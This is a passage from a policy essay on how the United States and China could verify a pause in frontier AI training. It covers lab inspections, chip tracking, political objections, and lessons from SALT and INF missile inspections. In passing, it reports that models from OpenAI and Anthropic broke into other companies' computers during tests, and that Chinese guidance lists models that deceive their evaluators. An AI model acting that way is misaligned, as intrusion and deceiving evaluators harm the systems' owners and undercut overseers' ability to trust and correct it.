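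These provisions would work better against a small country than against China or the United States. The council decides by consensus and initially has only those two members, so either could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The other government would still have its own intelligence services, and it would probably treat a refusal as evidence of cheating. But in a serious dispute, it would have to choose between tolerating the suspected violation and acting alone.

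### Whole-lab inspection

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, propose a simpler approach they call whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would put human inspectors inside each other's frontier laboratories.

Choussat and Khoja conclude that governments should let inspectors see their companies' secrets, which removes the need for devices that check chips without exposing those secrets. They are answering sceptics who argue for delay because no government would accept such exposure and the devices could not yet withstand a determined state, which might extract a chip's cryptographic keys or use a laser to flip bits inside it. Choussat and Khoja accept that the devices are immature.

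The inspectors would work beside employees in offices and data centres, question them, and examine the hardware. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's head of information security can see. They say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of every experiment, so a company would mainly have to let the inspectors read these records. AI systems could search the logs and flag suspicious entries for a person to examine.

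An inspector could look for a forbidden training run by starting with the jobs that use the most compute and asking what each is for. The same access would allow finer rules than a FLOP limit, since inspectors could check how long AI agents work without supervision, how much inference a company devotes to its own research, and which skills its reinforcement learning is meant to improve. Choussat and Khoja think such inspections could support many years of slower development, during which the two countries could build better verification tools.

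The obvious objection is that inspections would expose trade secrets, since an inspector from a rival state who can read a laboratory's code can also learn how to build its models. Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals can get most of this information already. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and post discoveries on company-wide chat, while spies can bribe employees, break into networks or hide spyware in equipment before delivery.

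This reply works best for ideas that an employee can remember, and less well for a model's parameters, which a thief has to copy from guarded computers. An inspector who knows how those computers are guarded could help the thief. The exchange would also be uneven if American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead, as Amodei says, because they would have more to lose by opening their records. Both sides would feel the effect of that loss if the agreement collapsed and each resumed training with the other's methods. An American government would accept this only if it feared an uncontrolled race more than the loss of its lead.

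Another objection is that inspectors would see only the laboratories they know about. To detect undeclared sites, Choussat and Khoja would have chip makers hand over their production and sales records, and auditors would compare the total number of chips with the number in declared data centres. Satellite images and electricity data would provide a further check.

The chip records would have to be very accurate. Suppose the makers had sold chips equivalent to ten million H100s and inspectors could find 9.8 million. The missing 2% might be broken or misrecorded, but they might also be running in a secret data centre, where 200,000 H100s could train the hypothetical model described earlier in about nine days. The real gap could be this large, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by late 2025. An audit would show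 roughly how many chips were missing, but investigators would still have to find them.

If a government refused inspections or later stopped allowing them, Choussat and Khoja would fall back on pressure, such as export controls, sabotage of key suppliers, or cyberattacks that corrupt training runs. That might slow a rival, but a government under attack would have little reason to let inspectors back in.

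### The Oxford Martin report

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford University's Martin School, examines how to check compliance without revealing secrets. They found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would need large investments in equipment. Detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, face severe political obstacles. They also found that near-term research and policy work could make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

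A training pause falls under what the paper calls regulating computations in data centres. According to the paper, states could not verify such rules if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Elsewhere it gives the time as "a few years".

They reached these judgements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small, distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors must cover small sites too. They also assumed that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to regulate in detail. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. Because the assumptions are pessimistic, their negative answer for today doesn't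 rule out a cruder pause, in which states accept more intrusion or switch off the chips they cannot check.

Their proposed system depends on a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. The string does not reveal the data, but it will no longer match if anyone changes them. Suppose that China wants to check an American laboratory:

1. As the laboratory's chips work, verification hardware produces commitments to the code and data they are using. The hardware could be a security feature that some AI chips already have, or a new device attached to the data centre's network.
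2. The laboratory sends the code and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries helped to build and guard, and whose contents neither can read.
3. Computers there recalculate the commitments. If they match, the laboratory has supplied the real data.
4. The computers then test whether the work broke the agreed rules, and China receives only the answer.

Both countries would have to inspect the laboratory's hardware and keep watching it, or the operator could route some of the work around the device. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips within several months of focused work, though they leave open how hard or expensive this would be at scale. Adding features to the chips themselves would take years, because manufacturers would first have to design and sell a new generation of chips. It would also be hard to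 prove to a foreign government that those features had no hidden purpose.

### Why it matters that so few companies make the chips

All these plans would be much harder if many companies could make AI chips. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the German company Zeiss supplies their mirrors. Each machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders.

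Manufacturing is almost as concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Scher guessed in his talk that about three factories make the main processors for all the world's AI chips, so inspectors could record every chip as it leaves. According to the online supplement, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce this supply chain.

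This gives a coalition a way to count new chips and put pressure on countries that do not join. Under the MIRI treaty, only members could readily buy AI chips, and factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. The council could also cap annual production, so that no country built up enough chips to develop superintelligence quickly after leaving the treaty.

Tracking the supply chain is less useful for finding chips that customers already have. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a coalition that tracked every new one would gradually learn where most of the world's chips were. Scher and colleagues consider this insufficient because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total, so they insist on searching for existing chips as well.

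Politics complicates control of the factories. TSMC is in Taiwan, which could hardly sign a treaty alongside China because Beijing claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear energy, in which Taiwan accepts international inspections under a separate agreement although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China is also building its own supply chain, partly in response to American export controls. The more chips China makes at home, the less a coalition could learn from TSMC's records and the more it would depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

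### Where the proposals disagree

Choussat and Khoja would rely on people from the start. In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues regard human inspectors as a useful addition that states could introduce quickly, but they doubt that an agreement should rely on inspectors alone, because people can be unreliable and pose security risks. The MIRI treaty would begin with inspectors and move towards controls built into chips, the part of the technology that Harack and colleagues doubt most. Aaron Scher of MIRI also contributed to the Oxford report, so these differences don't divide neatly into rival camps.

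Choussat and Khoja propose a slowdown in which frontier laboratories keep working under tighter rules, while MIRI would end frontier training altogether. A complete halt is easier to check because inspectors need only establish whether a large training run is taking place. Rules that let work continue burden companies less, but they require inspectors to judge what a piece of research is for.

Secret government projects are a problem for both whole-lab inspection and the MIRI treaty. Whole-lab inspection covers companies, and neither government is likely to let the other's officials read the logs of a military data centre. The MIRI treaty would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though its authors admit that other members might find this unfair. Under either plan, such sites would be an obvious place for a state to cheat.

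Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, who proposed redirecting risky research, are less confident that governments could act now. They want the United States to speed up work on verification technology, and they think their plan for pacing would be impossible without preparation. Choussat and Khoja would presumably answer that only plans that try to protect the companies' secrets need such preparation.

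### Political will

Events in September 2026 support the claim that political will is scarce. Days after Amodei proposed pacing, China's foreign ministry accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives", according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which relayed a Washington Post report. China's minister of state security complained that some countries use national security as a pretext to deny others advanced technology. President Trump also rejected a slowdown. But none of them was responding to an offer of mutual inspection. Amodei had called for limits on AI while describing China as an authoritarian country that might misuse it.

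There are also signs that the politics could change. Later that month the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that official Chinese guidance now lists self-improving models and models that deceive their evaluators among the risks of AI. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, although no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory there. In the United States, 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), but that does not mean they would support having Chinese inspectors in San Francisco.

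How much political will a pause needs also depends on the technology. Leaders would have to be very frightened to open their best laboratories to a rival, but less frightened to accept a device that could prove compliance without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that states spent decades solving the problem of how to verify the Chemical Weapons Convention before they agreed to it. Work on verification could therefore bring a pause closer, even if Choussat and Khoja are right that governments could verify one with existing means.

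Much of this remains untested. Neither country has let the other's officials inspect a frontier laboratory. The evaluators now at Anthropic are the closest example, but the company invited them and they do not work for a rival government. Harack and colleagues say the network devices and the neutral data centre need more research, and Scher calls verifying a ban on AI research one of the weak points in his plan. Specialists from both countries have at least begun to work on these questions together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) did so in November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

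The two governments could learn a good deal before committing to a pause. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty begins with exchanges of information and includes joint tests of ways to check how chips are being used. The governments could run these tests at one ordinary commercial data centre in each country, where visiting inspectors would look for a training run that the operator was trying to hide.

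## The view that a pause should not be sought

Some opponents would reject a pause even if China offered one with inspections. Some are officials who want the United States to win the AI race, and others are critics who think limits would protect the companies asking for them from competition. Still others think stopping would do harm, or fear the power a government would need to enforce a halt. Someone can hold one of these views and reject the rest, so each needs its own answer.

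### Winning the race

President Trump rejected Amodei's September essay within a day. He told reporters on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. On 26 September, after three days of talks with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. In Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit that Xi chaired, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He conceded that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

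His allies make similar arguments. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", TheWrap reports. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, argued on 20 November that a technological lead is America's best defence against hackers who use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

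One reason for the United States to refuse a joint pause is that its lead in models depends partly on chips. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". A pause would preserve the American lead at first, but a long one would give China's chip industry time to catch up unless the agreement also limited chip-making. China would then be in a stronger position when training resumed.

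The leader also has more to lose if inspections expose trade secrets. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said in September. He was talking about sharing technology in general, but the objection applies even more strongly to whole-lab inspection.

The case for racing also assumes that the winner will control what it has built. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official values winning at 100, losing at 0 and a lasting joint pause at 50, and gives the United States a 70% chance of winning. Racing is worth 70 to him, so he should refuse the pause. But if he also sees a 40% chance that the race ends with AI beyond anyone's control, an outcome he values at 0, racing is worth only 0.6 × 70 = 42, and he should accept. Two officials who agree about China could therefore still disagree about a pause because they disagree about the risk of losing control of AI.

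Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, gives the best reply to the argument from national advantage. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI would consist of. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses more AI in its factories. A lead matters militarily when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disabling the other side's weapons through a cyberattack. Turning a better model into better drones also takes minerals, factories and trained engineers.

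Bauschard also notices a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that governments will keep control of it. Bauschard also fears that the race could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the American advantage became permanent.

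This reply shows that officials who want to refuse a pause need to say what they expect to win and how they would keep control of it, but it leaves open whether a pause would be safe for the United States.

### Protecting incumbents

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, thinks the companies calling for limits would profit from them. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026 he called a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead. These remarks appear in a partisan article, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through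 Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. He objected to their also wanting relief from antitrust law, a government approval process, and evaluators to police competitors that were not at the frontier. If they refused to slow down without these, he would conclude that they had wanted regulatory capture all along. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) prints the post, and The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports it more neutrally.

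The economic argument is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If complying with a testing law cost $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, but a start-up that had raised $60 million would use up all its money in three years. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, makes this argument about audits and cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years of regulating American airlines. In September, the investor Michael Burry similarly called the proposed slowdown "self-serving" because competitors were catching up, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*.

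A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October, giving the company's critics more material. *AI #191*, by thezvi, describes the draft as similar to an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. A company that writes its own regulation invites suspicion, although complying with a weak law would also cost newcomers less.

Jack Clark of Anthropic had replied to the general charge a year earlier. He favoured simple rules with thresholds high enough to exempt start-ups, and said these could benefit the whole industry. Such thresholds protect a company while it is small, but do less for one that is about to challenge Anthropic, because a company that close to the frontier would be above them.

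Whether a pause would protect incumbents depends on where it sets the limit. If the limit were the capability of today's best model, rivals could still catch up with the leaders. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, however, OpenAI could keep selling Astra while no newcomer could legally train a model to match it. Sacks's charge would be a strong objection to that design unless the treaty also made companies withdraw their existing models or license them to rivals.

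Sacks would instead rely on companies slowing down voluntarily and on product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm its products cause. He argues that the threat of lawsuits and customers' dislike of unpredictable models already give companies reason to be careful. But a leader that stops alone delays the frontier only until its nearest rival catches up. And a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed that amount.

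Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion that Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, but he wants more government enforcement. He doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which she once headed, could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. If the problem is the laboratories' self-interest, it is better for public officials to write and enforce the limits than to have no limits.

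### Harm from stopping

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, made an early case that a pause would be dangerous. She argued that it would weaken safety research, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. She also argued that it would make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely and drive development underground or into countries with looser rules.

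Her last point applies mainly to a pause that only some countries join. The other two would apply even if every country complied.

Safety researchers learn by trying methods on real models and seeing what fails. A method that keeps a weak model honest may not work on a stronger one that can tell when people are testing it, and researchers could not check this during a pause. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal on similar grounds.

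The argument has become weaker as models have improved. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other companies' computers during tests, so researchers now have plenty of misbehaviour to study. A ban on training need not stop them from studying it, but they would need to train some models to test their remedies, so a total ban would harm their work more than a limit that allowed small training runs.

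The fear of a sudden jump rests on the fact that a pause stops training but may not stop the things that make training more powerful. Companies could keep buying chips, and researchers could keep finding more efficient methods. If the pause lasts *t* years, then

jump = (yearly growth in chips × yearly growth in efficiency)^t

Suppose that each year the number of chips doubles and better methods triple what each chip can achieve. After a two-year pause, developers could train with (2 × 3)² = 36 times as much effective compute as before. Without the pause, they would have passed through the intermediate levels one at a time, with a chance to notice problems at each.

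Negotiators could make the restart gradual. If the limit on training doubled every three months, developers would need about 15 months to use all of a 36-fold increase. The growth figures would also be lower in practice, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training. MIRI's treaty would go further by capping chip production and banning research into more efficient training. But if the agreement collapsed, there would be no gradual restart, and both sides would have the chips and the motive to train as fast as they could.

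A simpler objection is that a pause delays the benefits of the next models. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that AI was producing "extraordinary prosperity and growth", and Amodei counts its benefits among his reasons for calling a pause undesirable. If a future model would speed up the search for a cancer drug by a year, some patients would die because the model was delayed. People could still use existing models, though, so they would lose only the additional benefits of better ones. They would lose far less in a six-month delay than in a ban lasting decades, and whether either is justified depends on how dangerous the next models are.

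Critics who think the danger is remote think the drawbacks of any delay outweigh its benefits. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Anthropic's June warning a "bait and switch" because its evidence came mostly from programming tools that people supervise. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that limits in the physical world would slow self-improvement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis by Yao Xu and four colleagues, reports both criticisms. Both are reasons not to pause now, but someone who accepts them could still want governments to prepare for a pause in case the evidence changes.

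### The power to enforce a halt

Enforcing a pause would give governments unusual powers. Under the plans of Scher, Choussat and their colleagues, foreign inspectors would read company messages, officials would track small clusters of chips, and states could bomb a data centre as a last resort. A ban on research into efficient training could also make it an offence for individual scientists to publish an idea.

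These powers would probably have to grow over time, because better training methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs. If efficiency triples each year, a forbidden run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, and inspectors would have to monitor much smaller sites. Banning efficiency research would slow this, but it would also mean more control over what scientists may study.

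The United States government has already used such power without clear rules. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic complied by withdrawing both models for all users.

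An earlier dispute is more worrying for anyone who fears concentrated power. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to the Fudan analysis, the department asked Anthropic to remove those clauses, and Anthropic refused. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defense secretary declared the company a security risk. If the same officials had also controlled permission to train new models, Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse.

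Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, draws the opposite lesson from the Mythos case. He blames the improvised controls on Congress's failure to write a law. A statute could set thresholds and specify which officials may act, and companies could challenge those officials in court. Governments could monitor a few very large data centres and leave ordinary computer users alone. These measures address the fear that governments would use their power arbitrarily better than the fear that their power would grow. A short pause limited to the biggest training runs would require little surveillance of individuals, but a ban lasting decades might require a lot.

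### How China received the proposals

Two days after Amodei published his September essay, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that presented containment of China as a concern for safety. The newspaper also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would make a loss of control more likely.

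Amodei had given grounds for this reading, because in the same essay he warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and urged the US government to keep China from getting advanced chips.

The Fudan analysis appeared in June in response to Anthropic's original pause proposal. Yao and colleagues doubt Anthropic's motives because the proposal came so close to the company's stock-market filing. They note that the company's limits on military use mainly protect Americans. They also cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese reader is unlikely to see a company with such ties to American intelligence as a neutral sponsor of a global pause.

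Opponents of a pause also raise practical objections. The US military is moving leading companies' AI onto classified networks, where outsiders can see even less of it than in private data centres. The technology might also advance several generations before the parties could negotiate and sign a pause. This is a serious problem for an agreement about particular capabilities, but a ban on all large training runs would be less likely to go out of date.

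Yao and colleagues add that thousands of start-ups and academic laboratories work on AI, so no agreement could cover everyone. But a pause on frontier training would need to cover only the few organizations that can train frontier models. The analysis treats both countries' participation as essential but does not specify the terms on which China might take part.

Xi has promoted a different idea of cooperation. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new injustices. He supports open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. The country that is behind has reason to dislike a pause, because it might make that country's position permanent. Better inspections would not solve this problem, because China would see an agreement that preserves the American lead as containment, and Trump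 would not accept one that lets China catch up.

### What the governments agreed to

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. None of these measures limits how much or how fast a company trains its models.

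Trump and Xi had agreed days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the two sides to meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the plan as part of an eight-point consensus.

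On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. A week later neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

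The leaders met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the official Chinese news agency said Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the incident channel is still only an agreement in principle and that its scope is unclear. It mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and China had threatened countermeasures.

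In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad Amir explains why governments find such modest agreements easier than a pause. A country that stops training loses out if its rival cheats. But an army has its own reasons to keep its weapons from starting a war without orders, whatever the other side does, and both sides gain from a line of communication in a crisis. Amir hopes that keeping these agreements will build trust that could lead to deeper cooperation.

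The incident channel might eventually help with a pause, because it would give each government an official way to warn the other that a model had done something dangerous. At present, such a warning would not require either government to stop a training run.

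## Can a training run be hidden in a way a missile silo cannot?

Favaro and Clark chose a demanding comparison for AI, because missiles in silos are among the easiest weapons to count. A silo can't be moved, and digging one takes many months, so satellites have plenty of chances to photograph the hole, the cranes and the new road. Hardly anyone digs such a shaft for another purpose. Once analysts had found all of a country's silos, they knew how many missiles it could fire from them without reloading.

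### Silos, mobile missiles and warheads

In 1972, US President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an agreement that depended on these features. This was the Interim Agreement, signed at the end of SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, researchers had worked intensively on ways to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory.

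The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, according to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972). The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the resulting ceilings at 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones. Each country could replace old missiles with new ones but could not "significantly" enlarge the silos. The negotiators took that to mean by more than 10–15%, a limit an analyst could check by measuring a photograph.

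Each government would monitor the other using its own "national technical means", such as satellites and signals interception. Both promised not to interfere with these means or impede them by deliberate concealment, so camouflage became a violation whatever was underneath. A pause agreement could copy this rule by forbidding governments to disguise data centres. Inspectors who found a disguised one would not have to prove what it had computed to establish a violation.

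Satellites were much worse at counting anything that moved. The United States wanted to ban mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, which can drive away between satellite passes. It withdrew the proposal six days before the signing and instead declared that it would consider deploying such launchers inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The agreement also set no limit on warheads, so both sides could add more to the missiles in their silos. No treaty between Washington and Moscow has ever limited warheads in storage, which are harder still to count because each is small enough to travel by lorry and fit in any guarded bunker.

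The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which Favaro and Clark cite as a hopeful precedent, dealt mainly with mobile missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and, for the first time, relied on extensive on-site inspection. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 were American.

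The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives the number of inspections up to June 1994:

| Type of inspection | By Americans | By Soviets or Russians |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, to check the declared sites and missiles | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination, to watch the missiles' destruction | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out, to confirm that a site had stopped treaty-related work | 100 | 27 |
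| Quota, at short notice | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring at a factory | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

Up to 30 inspectors also lived outside a missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked vehicles as they left. The Americans had reason to watch Votkinsk because it had made the banned SS-20 and now made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that looks much like the earlier missile from the outside, as *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains. The treaty also provided for opening the roofs of mobile-missile shelters, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

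The two governments could therefore control mobile missiles, which were much harder to count than silos, but only by letting each other's inspectors in. Whether a training run is more like a silo or a mobile missile depends first on its size.

### What a frontier run looks like from outside

The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited Grok 4 as the largest known that September, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, still listed it as the largest in July 2026. Developers usually keep these figures secret, and Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The biggest runs of 2026 were therefore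 probably larger, so the numbers below are better read as a minimum for a new frontier model.

At the 40% of rated speed assumed earlier, an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) therefore needs 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶), or about 145,000 chips. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, which would be about 100,000 chips over the same 100 days. Epoch's number is lower because its figures imply a higher speed per chip, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

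An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. To estimate the electricity used to train Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 for the other computer hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because chips average less than their maximum draw during training. The result is roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. For 145,000 chips, the average is about 185 megawatts and the peak nearly 250, so 200 megawatts is a fair round figure. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours in total, as much as 31 average wind turbines produce in a year.

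Nearly all the electricity a large AI data center uses ends up as heat, and the cooling equipment takes up a lot of space outdoors. The site also needs a large grid connection or its own power station. According to Epoch AI, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity in 2019 could draw 13 megawatts, whereas xAI's first Colossus could draw 280.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Google data centre in Nebraska that is close to the size in this example. Epoch estimates that it holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, has 237 megawatts of power to run them and cost $9 billion. Epoch is a small non-profit, but it can estimate the capacity of a frontier data centre remotely, using satellite pictures, regulatory filings and a model that estimates power from visible cooling equipment.

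The largest sites are also becoming easier to find as they grow. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, compared with 100,000 for the leading data centres of mid-2024. The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The Federation of American Scientists, long known for its work on nuclear weapons, follows this construction in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

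In November 2025, Epoch's catalogue covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered, 404 Media reported. By the end of March 2026 the figure was 26%, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Epoch looked for the largest sites first and thinks it has missed few that are bigger than those it lists. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories and social media posts among its main leads. A government building a secret data centre would try to prevent all of these, so the catalogue only shows how visible large data centres are when nobody is trying to hide them.

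### Seeing the building and knowing what it computes

Epoch AI can estimate how many chips the Omaha site holds, but it marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". It also notes that neighbouring buildings at such sites might not share a network. Epoch already had estimates of who owned the world's AI chips, but these did not show who used them or for what. In September 2026 it began publishing separate estimates of use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

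Heat gives a little more information. The British satellite company SatVu says its thermal images can show whether a site is operating, day or night, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. If this is right, and it is plausible, the images would help inspectors check that a data centre was off, but they would not show what a running one was computing. Researchers can distinguish training from other work by clamping a probe to a chip's power supply, as in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), but this requires someone inside the data centre.

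Analysts who counted missile silos had a mild form of the same problem. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the construction of "special-purpose silos" first among the alleged Soviet violations of SALT I. American satellites had found the new shafts, but there was a dispute over whether they were for missiles or, as Moscow maintained, for launch control.

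Doubt about how a data centre is being used never goes away, because an operator can switch it from serving customers to training a model by changing the software. Turning a command bunker into a missile launcher, by contrast, takes building work that a satellite might photograph. Several companies already own sites large enough for the run described above, so a country that wanted to cheat might not have to build anything.

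The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives detectability as a reason to build verification around computing power, but it is comparing computing power with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. This is consistent with Favaro and Clark, because computing hardware is easier to find than an algorithm, but its use is still harder to establish than the use of a silo.

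### How small a data centre can satellites find?

Inspectors would check declared data centres during a pause, so a cheat might prefer an undeclared one, which would be harder to find if it were small. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and worked out how small a data centre would have to be to avoid detection.

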